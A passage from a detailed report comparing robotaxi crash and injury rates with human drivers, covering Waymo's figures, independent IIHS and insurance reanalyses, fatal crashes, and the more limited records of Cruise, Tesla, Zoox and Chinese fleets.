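|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
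| Lateral, such as sideswipes | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided. The 96% reduction in intersection crashes is too large to come only from Waymo's cars obeying signals and giving way. In a typical intersection collision, one driver has the right of way and the other fails to yield. If that holds for most of the 404 expected crashes, the other driver would have made the mistake in roughly 200 of them. Waymo had 15 intersection crashes in total, so its cars must also be avoiding most of the collisions that other people start.

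In single-vehicle crashes, usually only the driver is at fault. Waymo had 2 such crashes, while human drivers would have had 72. None of Waymo's set off an airbag, compared with 54 expected for human drivers. Speeding, alcohol and inattention cause many human crashes of this kind, and alcohol and inattention do not affect the software.

The results are weaker for some rarer types of crash. Among crashes with an airbag deployment, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes against 13 expected, and 19 secondary crashes against 30 expected. Neither difference is statistically significant. Other drivers may well have caused most of these crashes, since a car can do little about a vehicle that crosses the centre line at speed, but the counts alone cannot show that.

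### The floor set by other drivers

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and almost half of Waymo's. Human drivers would be expected to have 169 of these crashes over the same distance. Each one has a striking car and a struck car, so the human drivers should be the ones struck in about 85. Waymo had 88, close to the number expected for a driver who never ran into anyone but was hit at the average rate.

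Waymo's cars appear to hit other vehicles rarely but get hit about as often as human-driven cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) checks this directly, using all companies' federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. In rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the driverless car was the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck (confidence interval 5 to 23). Human drivers are in each position equally often. Under a stricter definition of driverless operation, which leaves almost only Waymo's cars, the figure was 11 per 100.

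The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and this affects which car appears to have struck the other. Jang used a language model to identify the striking car from the descriptions. The model identified the automated car in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was the striking car. The ratios above avoid this problem because they use the recorded points of contact.

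When a human-driven car is in a crash that sets off an airbag in any vehicle involved, an airbag fires in that car about two-thirds of the time. For a Waymo, the share is about one in six. Frontal airbags usually fire in the car that runs into something, so the lower share is what we would expect if other vehicles were mostly hitting the Waymo.

Other drivers therefore limit how far Waymo's crash rate can fall. If better software could prevent none of the 88 front-to-rear and 23 secondary crashes, perfect driving in every other situation would cut the total from 183 to 111. The reduction against human drivers would rise from 82% to 89%, a reliability gain of about a fifth of a nine. If the crash rate stopped falling near this level, the software could still be improving. The software's own mistakes are also probably rarer than the rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles suggests.

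The floor is not completely fixed, because a car that brakes abruptly or stops unexpectedly can cause others to hit it from behind. Jang looked for signs of this by comparing how often automated and human-driven vehicles were stationary at impact. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the automated cars were stationary, compared with 65% of the human-driven vehicles. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, however, the figures were 65% and 6%. The rear-end result is only partly reassuring, because a car that brakes too hard may still be moving when the car behind hits it.

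Waymo's own figures do not rule out some effect of this kind. A rear impact on an empty Waymo is less likely to count as an injury crash because nobody is inside to be hurt. Counting only crashes in which an airbag deployed avoids most of that problem. Waymo had 34 front-to-rear crashes of this type, compared with about 28 expected for an average driver who was only ever struck. The difference could be due to chance, but the figures give no sign that Waymo is better than other drivers at avoiding being hit from behind. Gentler or earlier braking might be one way to improve.

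### Limits of the comparison

Almost half of Waymo's recent California miles had no passenger, which makes its injury rate look better by comparison because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. In the more severe crashes that Jang examined, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty automated car and 44% of those with an occupied one, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. Empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. If every Waymo had carried a passenger and the same proportions applied, its injury rate would be roughly 1.0 per million miles instead of 0.67, and the reduction relative to human drivers would be 72% instead of 82%. This is a crude estimate, since trips with passengers may take different routes at different times.

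Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbag crashes, which do not depend on whether the car has passengers, show an equally large reduction. The figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists support this reply, because their injuries depend little on whether anyone is in the Waymo. These three groups together had 24 crashes, compared with 201 expected, a reduction of 88%.

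The comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles so far and plans to report the two kinds of road separately. Until then, the published rates don't show how well its cars merge at speed or respond to stopped traffic ahead on a freeway. They also don't show how the cars perform in snow, because these cities lack it, and weighting by location cannot correct for that.

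Time of day may also bias the results. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day. If robotaxis do a larger share of their driving late at night than private cars do, the human benchmark is too low and the published results understate Waymo's advantage, whereas a smaller share would mean they overstate it.

The benchmark also covers all human drivers in the area, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo defends this by saying that the study measures the effect on the status quo. That is the right question for public health, since a city's crashes come from all its drivers. But the benchmark is easier to beat than one based only on careful, sober drivers. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for that group because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers might be the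 most natural comparison, but data on them are not publicly available in enough detail either.

Even so, a careful driver would find Waymo's injury rate hard to match. That driver would still be hit from behind, which at the average rate accounts for about 85 injury crashes over this distance. To stay within Waymo's total of 183, the driver would have to avoid nearly nine in ten of the other injury crashes an average driver would have. Some people may manage that, but we can't tell how many from this comparison.

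Waymo's cars are also newer than most of the cars in the benchmark, and newer cars have better safety equipment. Automatic emergency braking, for example, roughly halves the number of crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. According to Waymo, these make up about a quarter of all crashes, so fitting the system to every human-driven car would prevent roughly one crash in eight. That would narrow the gap but leave most of it. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, also suggests that newer cars explain only a small part of the gap. Waymo's rate of bodily injury claims was 92% below that of all human-driven cars and 90% below that of those from model years 2018 to 2021.

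## Independent checks on the crash comparison

Waymo's researchers designed the comparison behind its published crash rates, so it matters whether people outside the company get similar results. The most thorough outside check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with an injury.

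Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues instead left the police records as they were and removed the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

### The insurance institute's recount

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies file updates and two companies sometimes report the same crash. Removing these left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. They also excluded two with unusable descriptions, which left 736 crashes from all companies.

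For each crash, Teoh and colleagues asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They counted every crash in which an airbag deployed. They settled on "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and included both groups, which together made up 22% of the total. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles. The human figures come from police records for the urban areas around the same four cities, excluding freeways, and cover about 900,000 crashed vehicles over 222 billion miles.

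The table gives crashed vehicles per million miles, with Waymo's rate first.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | All police-reportable crashes | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four areas | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 / 4.06 | 0.28 / 1.49 |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 / 4.63 | 0.25 / 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 / 2.40 | 0.31 / 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 / 4.01 | 0.39 / 1.73 |
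| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 / 3.48 | 0.00 / 1.42 |

The 95% confidence interval is 60% to 75% for the overall reduction and 68% to 89% for the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, a larger share than human drivers did, which could distort the pooled figures. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there changes the reductions only slightly, to 67% overall and about 80% for injury crashes.

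The city results are much less certain. In Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4% higher, it had two crashes and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance, so the comparison is almost uninformative. In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes against about 38 expected, a 35% reduction, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 58%.

The injury result is based on 14 Waymo crashes and excludes seven more whose severity was unknown. If someone was hurt in all seven, the reduction would be about 72%. Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury count. Of the 31 crashes with nobody in the Waymo, 6 involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. But crashes with no injury were also 63% less common than for human drivers, even though some Waymo crashes fall into that group only because the car was empty.

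The result depends on three people's judgments about which crashes were worth reporting. They judged 64 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes reportable, or 17%. They would have had to include 203, or 55%, for Waymo's rate to equal the human one, so Waymo's rate would still be lower even if many individual cases were judged differently. Counting only the definite cases would raise the reduction in Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers to 88%.

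Teoh and colleagues checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the federal data. They found such signs in 16% of the crashes they had marked "no", 42% of the "maybe" group and 68% of the "yes" group. Those shares imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted, although they took the check as evidence that their count was, if anything, too high. Jang had a language model apply a similar test and got 26.8% instead of 22%. Raising Waymo's count in proportion would lower the overall reduction to 64% based on the count of 180, or 61% based on Jang's result.

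### Why the figures differ from Waymo's

The 68% covers crashes of every severity that a person would report, while Waymo's headline figures cover crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. For injury crashes, the two methods give almost the same result, 81% and 82%, even though Waymo's rate and the human rate are both about two and a half times higher in Waymo's version. Waymo counts every alleged injury and adds unreported crashes to the human rate, and the effects of these two choices on the comparison roughly cancel out.

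Most of the remaining disagreement is about San Francisco. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's human benchmarks would be 1.33 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, nearly identical to the 1.33 and 1.73 that Teoh and colleagues calculated. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark would be 4.56, compared with 1.27 for Teoh and colleagues.

Geography probably explains much of this. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area as their benchmark, including Oakland and other surrounding places, although Waymo then drove mainly within San Francisco. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive. This fits the question better, but the 90% injury reduction Waymo reports for the city depends heavily on the weighting. With the broader benchmark, the reduction in injury crashes is about 76%.

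Another possible cause of the low figure for all crashes is inconsistency in what counts as reportable, as Streetsblog (2026) suggested. The human data give this some support. Injury crashes make up 53% of police-reported human crashes in the San Francisco area, compared with 43% in Los Angeles, which has the same $1,000 reporting threshold. If police around San Francisco record fewer minor crashes, the human rate there is too low and Waymo's advantage looks smaller than it is.

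The study's data also stops at the end of 2024, so it covers less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's latest figures. It doesn't show whether the cars still perform as well after the expansion of 2025 and 2026.

### Insurance claims

Two studies by Swiss Re and Waymo use third-party liability claims instead of police records. These are claims that other people make against a driver or company for damage or injury. Someone with a dented car has a financial reason to make a claim, whether or not anyone called the police.

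*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), the first study, compared claims from 3.8 million driverless Waymo miles in San Francisco and Phoenix with Swiss Re data on claims against privately owned cars in the same zip codes. It found 0.78 property damage claims per million miles for Waymo, against 3.26 for human drivers, and no injury claims for Waymo. The Waymo property figure corresponds to only about three claims, but the upper confidence limit for a count of three would be 2.3 claims per million miles, which is still below the human rate.

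The second is the 25-million-mile study that found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars. Waymo reports that property damage claims were 88% lower than for all human-driven cars and 86% lower than for newer ones.

These reductions are probably larger than the crash reductions because liability claims depend partly on fault. When a human driver runs into the back of a stopped Waymo, the claim is normally against the human driver. The studies therefore come closer to measuring how often each kind of driver causes damage than how often it is in a crash.

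Their main statistical weakness is the human mileage, which Swiss Re had to estimate, as *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* points out. But the 88% reduction would disappear only if human drivers had driven about eight times as far as Swiss Re estimated.

The insurance claims are a separate source of data, but the studies are less independent than Swiss Re's involvement might suggest. Luigi Di Lillo was the lead author of both, but four of the second study's six authors had also written Waymo's crash-rate papers, and Waymo published the study.

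### Other reanalyses

Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so errors in Waymo's mileage cannot affect the result. Under a definition that left almost only Waymo's cars, the share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was between 0.16 and 0.42 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The result held under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang tried. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a smaller share, but that finding depends more on how the language model classified the crash descriptions.

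An earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which Jang summarises, is weak evidence about Waymo because it combined robotaxis with driver-assistance cars that still need a human driver. Its results seem less favourable. It compared crashes under matched conditions and found automated vehicles 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely while turning, though safer in most other conditions.

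The result least favorable to Waymo comes from researchers at Hunter College in New York and the advocacy group Open Plans, who reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. According to Changing Lanes, a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case, which means there were only three crashes. With so few, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Waymo's crashes also happened outside New York. The comparison doesn't show that Waymo is worse than professional drivers, and nobody has shown that it is better than they are at avoiding the most serious crashes.

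Individual crash reports give a better idea of what went wrong. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, a vehicle or cyclist ran into a moving Waymo. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and four were mixed or unclear. In one of those four, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 mph to 6 mph.

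Most of the mistakes the reviewers attributed to Waymo involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. A car trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's published injury rate excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo and the crash happened on a freeway.

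### What outside researchers still take from Waymo

In January 2026, before the IIHS study, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was still open. *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in The Argument, defended Waymo's record but agreed that the analysis would be "more credible if it didn't come from Waymo". It said that nobody else had done the analysis, even though the data were available. IIHS has now done much of that work.

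Its researchers still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions. A mileage error could explain the 68% reduction only if the cars had driven less than a third of the distance Waymo reported, which is hard to believe. The descriptions are a bigger concern. Jang found that 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment looked unreportable from the description alone, because it did not mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by using the separate airbag field, but the descriptions may omit other details too.

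The check will also be hard to repeat. Teoh and colleagues say that reading every crash description is unsustainable as fleets grow, and they want regulators to require monthly mileage reports from every company. A June 2025 change to the federal reporting rules should help by excluding more of the trivial crashes.

More mileage data can't settle what "safe" should mean. Streetsblog called the human standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues agree that performing better than human drivers does not make a fleet safe. A model of a consistently attentive driver offers a stricter standard, but so far only in simulation.

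Crash data also leave out near-misses and most traffic disruption. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo car blocking an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo replies that its figures include crashes in which someone hits one of its stopped cars. That is a fair answer about collisions, but the figures don't count patients who reach hospital late.

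### Fatal crashes

News reports describe three fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo:

- In San Francisco on January 19, 2025, an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it. An SUV hit the stopped vehicles at high speed, killing one person and injuring five, as Understanding AI reported.
- In Tempe, Arizona, on September 14, 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and, according to Waymo, yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and drove away, Boing Boing (2025) reported.
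- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV travelling at about 35 mph hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. The Waymo had already slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph, and he struck its left rear side. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported that police blamed nobody.

In all three crashes, the violent impact came from a human-driven vehicle, and the Waymo was stationary, moving slowly or had just been yielding. None involved the software driving into someone at speed. But some of the details come from Waymo, and these cases cannot show how often its cars contribute to deaths in less obvious ways, such as by stopping where other drivers do not expect it.

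They also don't establish a low fatality rate. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been involved in about six over its 271.3 million miles through June 2026. If the first two crashes above are the only ones in that period, Waymo had a third as many, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 6% chance of having two or fewer. The result is encouraging but falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the human rate only roughly matches Waymo's mix of cities.

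### Koopman's critique

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, is one of the best-known critics of Waymo's safety claims. His *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* objected to the message that Waymo's cars were already saving lives. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, he estimated that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death just to show that it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo has since grown too much for that estimate to apply, but his main point still holds because there have been too few fatal crashes to show whether Waymo saves lives.

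Koopman also doubts the wider statistical case. In a later discussion, he wrote that Waymo's claims are overstated, that they would not apply to other companies even if true, and that the net effect on safety at scale will take years to establish. Meanwhile, he expects the public to judge robotaxis one incident at a time. A low average crash rate would not excuse a car that endangers schoolchildren where a competent driver would not. But incidents alone cannot show whether a city has more or fewer injuries with robotaxis on its streets. Both kinds of evidence matter, because a fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a specific defect that needs fixing.

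Koopman is less convincing on injuries. The IIHS researchers used a different method and found almost the same reduction as Waymo did, so if Waymo's injury figure is greatly overstated, theirs probably is too. He is right that the result does not apply to other fleets, and Teoh and colleagues say the same.

Koopman also argues, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, that remote assistants do part of the driving when, for example, they tell a car the colour of a traffic light. He suggests that a Waymo might reasonably count as a Level 2 system for those few tens of seconds. Waymo says that its remote staff give guidance and never drive the cars. Koopman thinks the car and assistant should be evaluated together. The crash rates already do that, since they include every driverless mile whether or not the car asked for help, so his argument doesn't weaken the safety comparison.

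### Which results depend on one method

Police records, company crash reports and insurance claims all show that Waymo's cars injure people far less often per mile than average human drivers do on surface streets in the same areas. The reductions are 81%, 82% and 92% respectively, and each would still be large after allowing for plausible errors. All three rely on Waymo's mileage figures, but those would have to be several times too high to reverse the result.

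No outside team has reproduced Waymo's findings of a 95% reduction in serious injuries and an 86% reduction in injury crashes with cyclists. The serious-injury figure is based on three crashes, two of which were probably the fatal ones in San Francisco and Tempe. Teoh and colleagues found a cyclist crash rate 19% above the human rate, but that was also based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. The exact figure for San Francisco depends on which human drivers the benchmark includes.

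## The records of Cruise, Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Waymo's low injury rate could reflect what learned driving software can now achieve in general, or it could depend on how Waymo builds and runs its cars. Other fleets should help settle this, but the evidence from them is much more limited. Cruise, once Waymo's closest American rival, lost its California permit in 2023 and closed its robotaxi programme a year later. Tesla has driven less than 1% as many driverless miles as Waymo. Zoox runs about a hundred driverless cars. The Chinese companies have driven much further but publish almost nothing about their crashes.

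### Cruise

Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by the autumn of 2023. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise braked but struck her at about 19 mph and stopped with her underneath. The software classified the collision as a side impact, for which its standard response was to pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, which made her injuries much worse.

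Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misjudged where the pedestrian was at the moment of impact. Afterwards it did not recognise her as a person, although a side camera still had her legs in view. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision because it clears the road, but here it harmed her because of a single wrong classification.

Cruise estimated in its recall notice, which covered 950 cars, that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that drove 5 million miles would have a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision. A fleet with the same defect that drove 271.3 million miles, as Waymo has, would have 3 to 27 on average. A small fleet can therefore look safe despite a defect that would regularly hurt people in a large one.

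The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. The agency said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, since the company's early accounts of the crash left out the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

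The IIHS study gives a better idea of how often Cruise's cars crashed on average than one crash and a loss of trust do. It attributed 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise from 2021 to 2024, with and without a test driver aboard. With that many crashes, Cruise would have had to drive about 21 million miles to match the rate for human drivers around San Francisco, and 39 million to match Waymo's driverless rate. It drove about 5 million driverless miles, and it reported less than a million miles a year with test drivers in California. Cruise's cars probably crashed more often per mile than human drivers did, though the San Francisco benchmark rate may be too low.

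Cruise had reached the opposite conclusion in its own analysis, announcing in 2023 that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. The two comparisons used different definitions of a crash and different human benchmarks, so neither directly refutes the other. But the disagreement is a good reason to put more weight on Waymo's injury figures, which outsiders have checked, than on any company's unchecked figures.

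### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor on board, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). In January 2026 it began removing the monitors from the cars, at first moving them to a car that followed behind. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that the fleet had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by July 22 and 1 million by September 3. In September Tesla also started carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. NHTSA told reporters it was evaluating the launch, according to *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026).

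It is unclear how many of the cars now run without a monitor. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened a review of a petition about speeding in school zones, estimated in October that there were 1,000 Tesla robotaxis but did not count the unmonitored ones separately. Tesla's fleet averaged about 14,400 unsupervised miles a day between July 22 and September 3. If each car drove 100 to 200 miles a day, roughly 70 to 140 cars were driving unsupervised.

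Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's Austin robotaxis had crashed 14 times over an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or once every 57,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which would make Tesla's crash rate almost nine times as high.

That comparison is unfair to Tesla because it sets a count of Tesla's crashed vehicles against a count of human crashes. Counted by vehicle, the human rate is about one every 300,000 miles. Tesla's total also includes bumps that private motorists would never report. The IIHS researchers judged only 22% of the crashes in their federal data to be police-reportable. At that share, Tesla's rate would be about 3.9 per million miles, close to the 4.06 they found for human drivers. Tesla's share is probably higher, because the federal rules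 have excluded many trivial crashes since June 2025. At half, its rate would be about twice the human one. Either result would be disappointing, because the cars have an employee aboard to prevent crashes.

The fullest count of crashes by Tesla's cars without monitors comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by an analyst critical of the company. Federal reports through September list 24 driverless crashes, the first in May. Motorhead puts driverless mileage through September at nearly 2 million without giving a source, while Tesla's August pace would give about 1.4 million. The rate is therefore around 12 to 17 crashes per million miles. Waymo's California cars had 6.0 per million miles in the third quarter of 2026 under the state's broader definition. Tesla's rate is therefore at least twice Waymo's, even though the federal definition should leave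 out more minor crashes.

But Waymo has had far longer to improve. In a 2023 review of its first million rider-only miles, Waymo counted 20 contacts of any kind and no reported injuries. Tesla had 18 driverless crashes by the end of August, just before it reached a million miles. Waymo's count included lighter contacts, so its early record was probably better than Tesla's, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the two fleets today.

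Tesla's totals and its average daily mileage for late summer imply that its driverless robotaxis crashed about 18 times per million miles up to the end of July and 20 times in August, which is little change. Motorhead argues that they are becoming less safe because crashes jumped from 3 a month until July to 9 in August and stood at 6 in September, but mileage was rising just as fast. The rate had been 17.5 per million with monitors aboard, so it didn't jump when they left either. The monitors may have been preventing few crashes, or Tesla may have removed them first where driving was easiest.

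Tesla has too few reported injuries to be ranked against anyone. Motorhead found one driverless crash that led to a hospital visit. It appears to be a September crash in Dallas described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a car hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care. One injury crash in 1.4 million miles is about Waymo's rate, but the upper confidence limit is 4 per million miles, slightly above the average for human drivers in Waymo's areas.

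Tesla said in July that its unsupervised miles had produced no "notable" incidents. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that any reported incidents involved others hitting stationary Teslas, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. But the record since January also includes three crashes in which a remote employee was driving. Outsiders could not check such statements until recently, because Tesla had redacted every crash description as confidential. EVXL found that the company amended one July 2025 report five months later to add a hospitalization.

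The Cybercab crashed eight times in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that only four of these crashes happened in driverless service, all at about 5 mph or less. The two with reported injuries happened in higher-speed tests with a driver aboard.

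### Tesla's supervised-driving statistics

Tesla has billions of miles of data from customers who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, and it advertises a major-collision rate about one-ninth that of human drivers. But the customer prevents some of the software's crashes. Supervision can also add risk: IIHS warns that monotony tires drivers and that many trust these systems too much. The crash rate therefore can't show how the software would perform alone, as rider-only miles do.

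Customers also choose when to switch the system on and may take over where driving looks difficult. Motorhead calculates from Tesla's reports that 58% of the miles are on highways. Waymo's published comparison excludes highway miles.

The human benchmark is another weak point. Tesla divides all miles driven in the United States by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. No matching federal figures separate highways from other roads, so Tesla splits the national rate using the proportions in its own manually driven cars. It estimates the national rate of minor collisions the same way. Both estimates assume that the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features, has the same mix of crashes as a Tesla.

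Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could skew the national average in either direction, and it relies more on a comparison with Teslas that people drive themselves. This is better because the cars are alike, but it doesn't correct for customers using the software on easier stretches of road.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in federal filings that listed a Tesla driver-assistance system as engaged. Redactions in those filings make it hard for the public to judge what the software did and what the driver did.

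### Zoox

Amazon owns Zoox, which carries passengers in a purpose-built vehicle with no steering wheel. Its entire driverless fleet had 105 vehicles in July 2026. IIHS attributed 10 police-reportable crashes to Zoox through 2024, before it opened to the public, but a crash rate can't be calculated without mileage.

The most detailed public evidence about Zoox comes from its recalls. It issued at least five between early 2025 and July 2026. One ended an investigation that NHTSA had opened in May 2024, after Zoox vehicles braked suddenly and other drivers hit them from behind. Another, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), covered 270 vehicles. Their software could wrongly predict what a car would do when it approached slowly from the side and stopped, according to CarComplaintData (2025).

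Later that month Zoox reported a more disturbing defect. If a person was lying right beside a stopped or barely moving vehicle, the software could lose track of them and the vehicle could drive off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). Cruise's software had likewise lost track of someone very close to the car. Zoox had a separate system to detect impacts and alert remote staff, which would have helped if a collision had put the person there. In December 2025 the company recalled 332 vehicles, including test cars with drivers, because they crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*.

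The July 2026 recall followed a single event in Las Vegas. An empty Zoox drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene not yet marked off with cones, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) lists no injuries and no similar events, and Zoox had updated every vehicle by July 15.

Five recalls for such a small fleet are weak evidence of poor safety, because a company that recalls its software after one harmless event will have more recalls than one that waits for someone to get hurt. Mileage would be much more useful. If the 105 vehicles each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 1.6 million miles in five months. If Zoox were 80% safer than human drivers, that many miles would give it a good chance of showing that it has fewer injury crashes than they do.

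### Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, is the only fleet with driverless mileage on Waymo's scale. In the autumn of 2025, Baidu reported that the fleet had driven 240 million kilometres autonomously, including 140 million kilometres (87 million miles) fully driverless. It said that it no longer used safety drivers in any of the mainland Chinese cities it served.

*百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Apollo Go's total distance had passed 390 million kilometres by the end of October 2026 and that the service had reached 30 cities. This newer total does not separate out driverless distance. The driverless total would be about 180 million miles if every kilometre since the previous autumn had been driverless, but it is lower because Apollo Go still tests with drivers in some places. The fleet covered 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter of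 2026, and Waymo drove about one and a half times as far in California alone.

Baidu describes its safety record as excellent but gives no crash figures to support this. A few incidents have become public, including one in July 2024, when an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian in Wuhan, and another in August 2025, when a car carrying a passenger fell into a construction trench in Chongqing. Apollo Go's first 87 million driverless miles would have included about 58 injury crashes at Waymo's rate, and more than 300 at the rate of American city drivers. Chinese traffic is different, and Apollo Go's cars may drive more slowly, but the few incidents in the news are very unlikely to be the full list.

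Pony.ai and WeRide each had roughly a thousand robotaxis around the end of 2025. One of Pony.ai's cars caught fire in Beijing in May 2025, but nobody was hurt. Neither company has published crash counts and driverless miles in a form that lets outsiders calculate a crash rate.

Chinese rules provide little public crash data. National rules for road tests, issued in 2021, require companies to inform local authorities within 24 hours of a crash that kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle. The authorities do not have to publish these reports, and China has no national crash database like the American one. The 24-hour rule does not cover minor injuries and light collisions, which are common enough to measure a fleet's safety. The Chinese fleets therefore show that several companies can run driverless services at scale, but not how safe those services are.

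### Crashes without miles

In the United States, crash reports are public but mileage usually isn't, because the federal order requires companies to report only crashes. Of the 159 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 70 involved companies other than Waymo, and the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any of them.

| Fleet | Latest known size | Driverless miles made public | Crash reports public? | Status in late 2026 |
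|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 | 271.3 million (June 2026) | Yes | Expanding |
| Cruise | 950 (2023) | About 5 million (2023) | Yes | Closed |
| Tesla | About 1,000, some perhaps with monitors | 1 million (September 2026) | Yes | Expanding |
| Zoox | 105 | No regular figures | Yes | Operating |
| Apollo Go | More than 1,000 (2025) | 87 million (autumn 2025) | No | Expanding |
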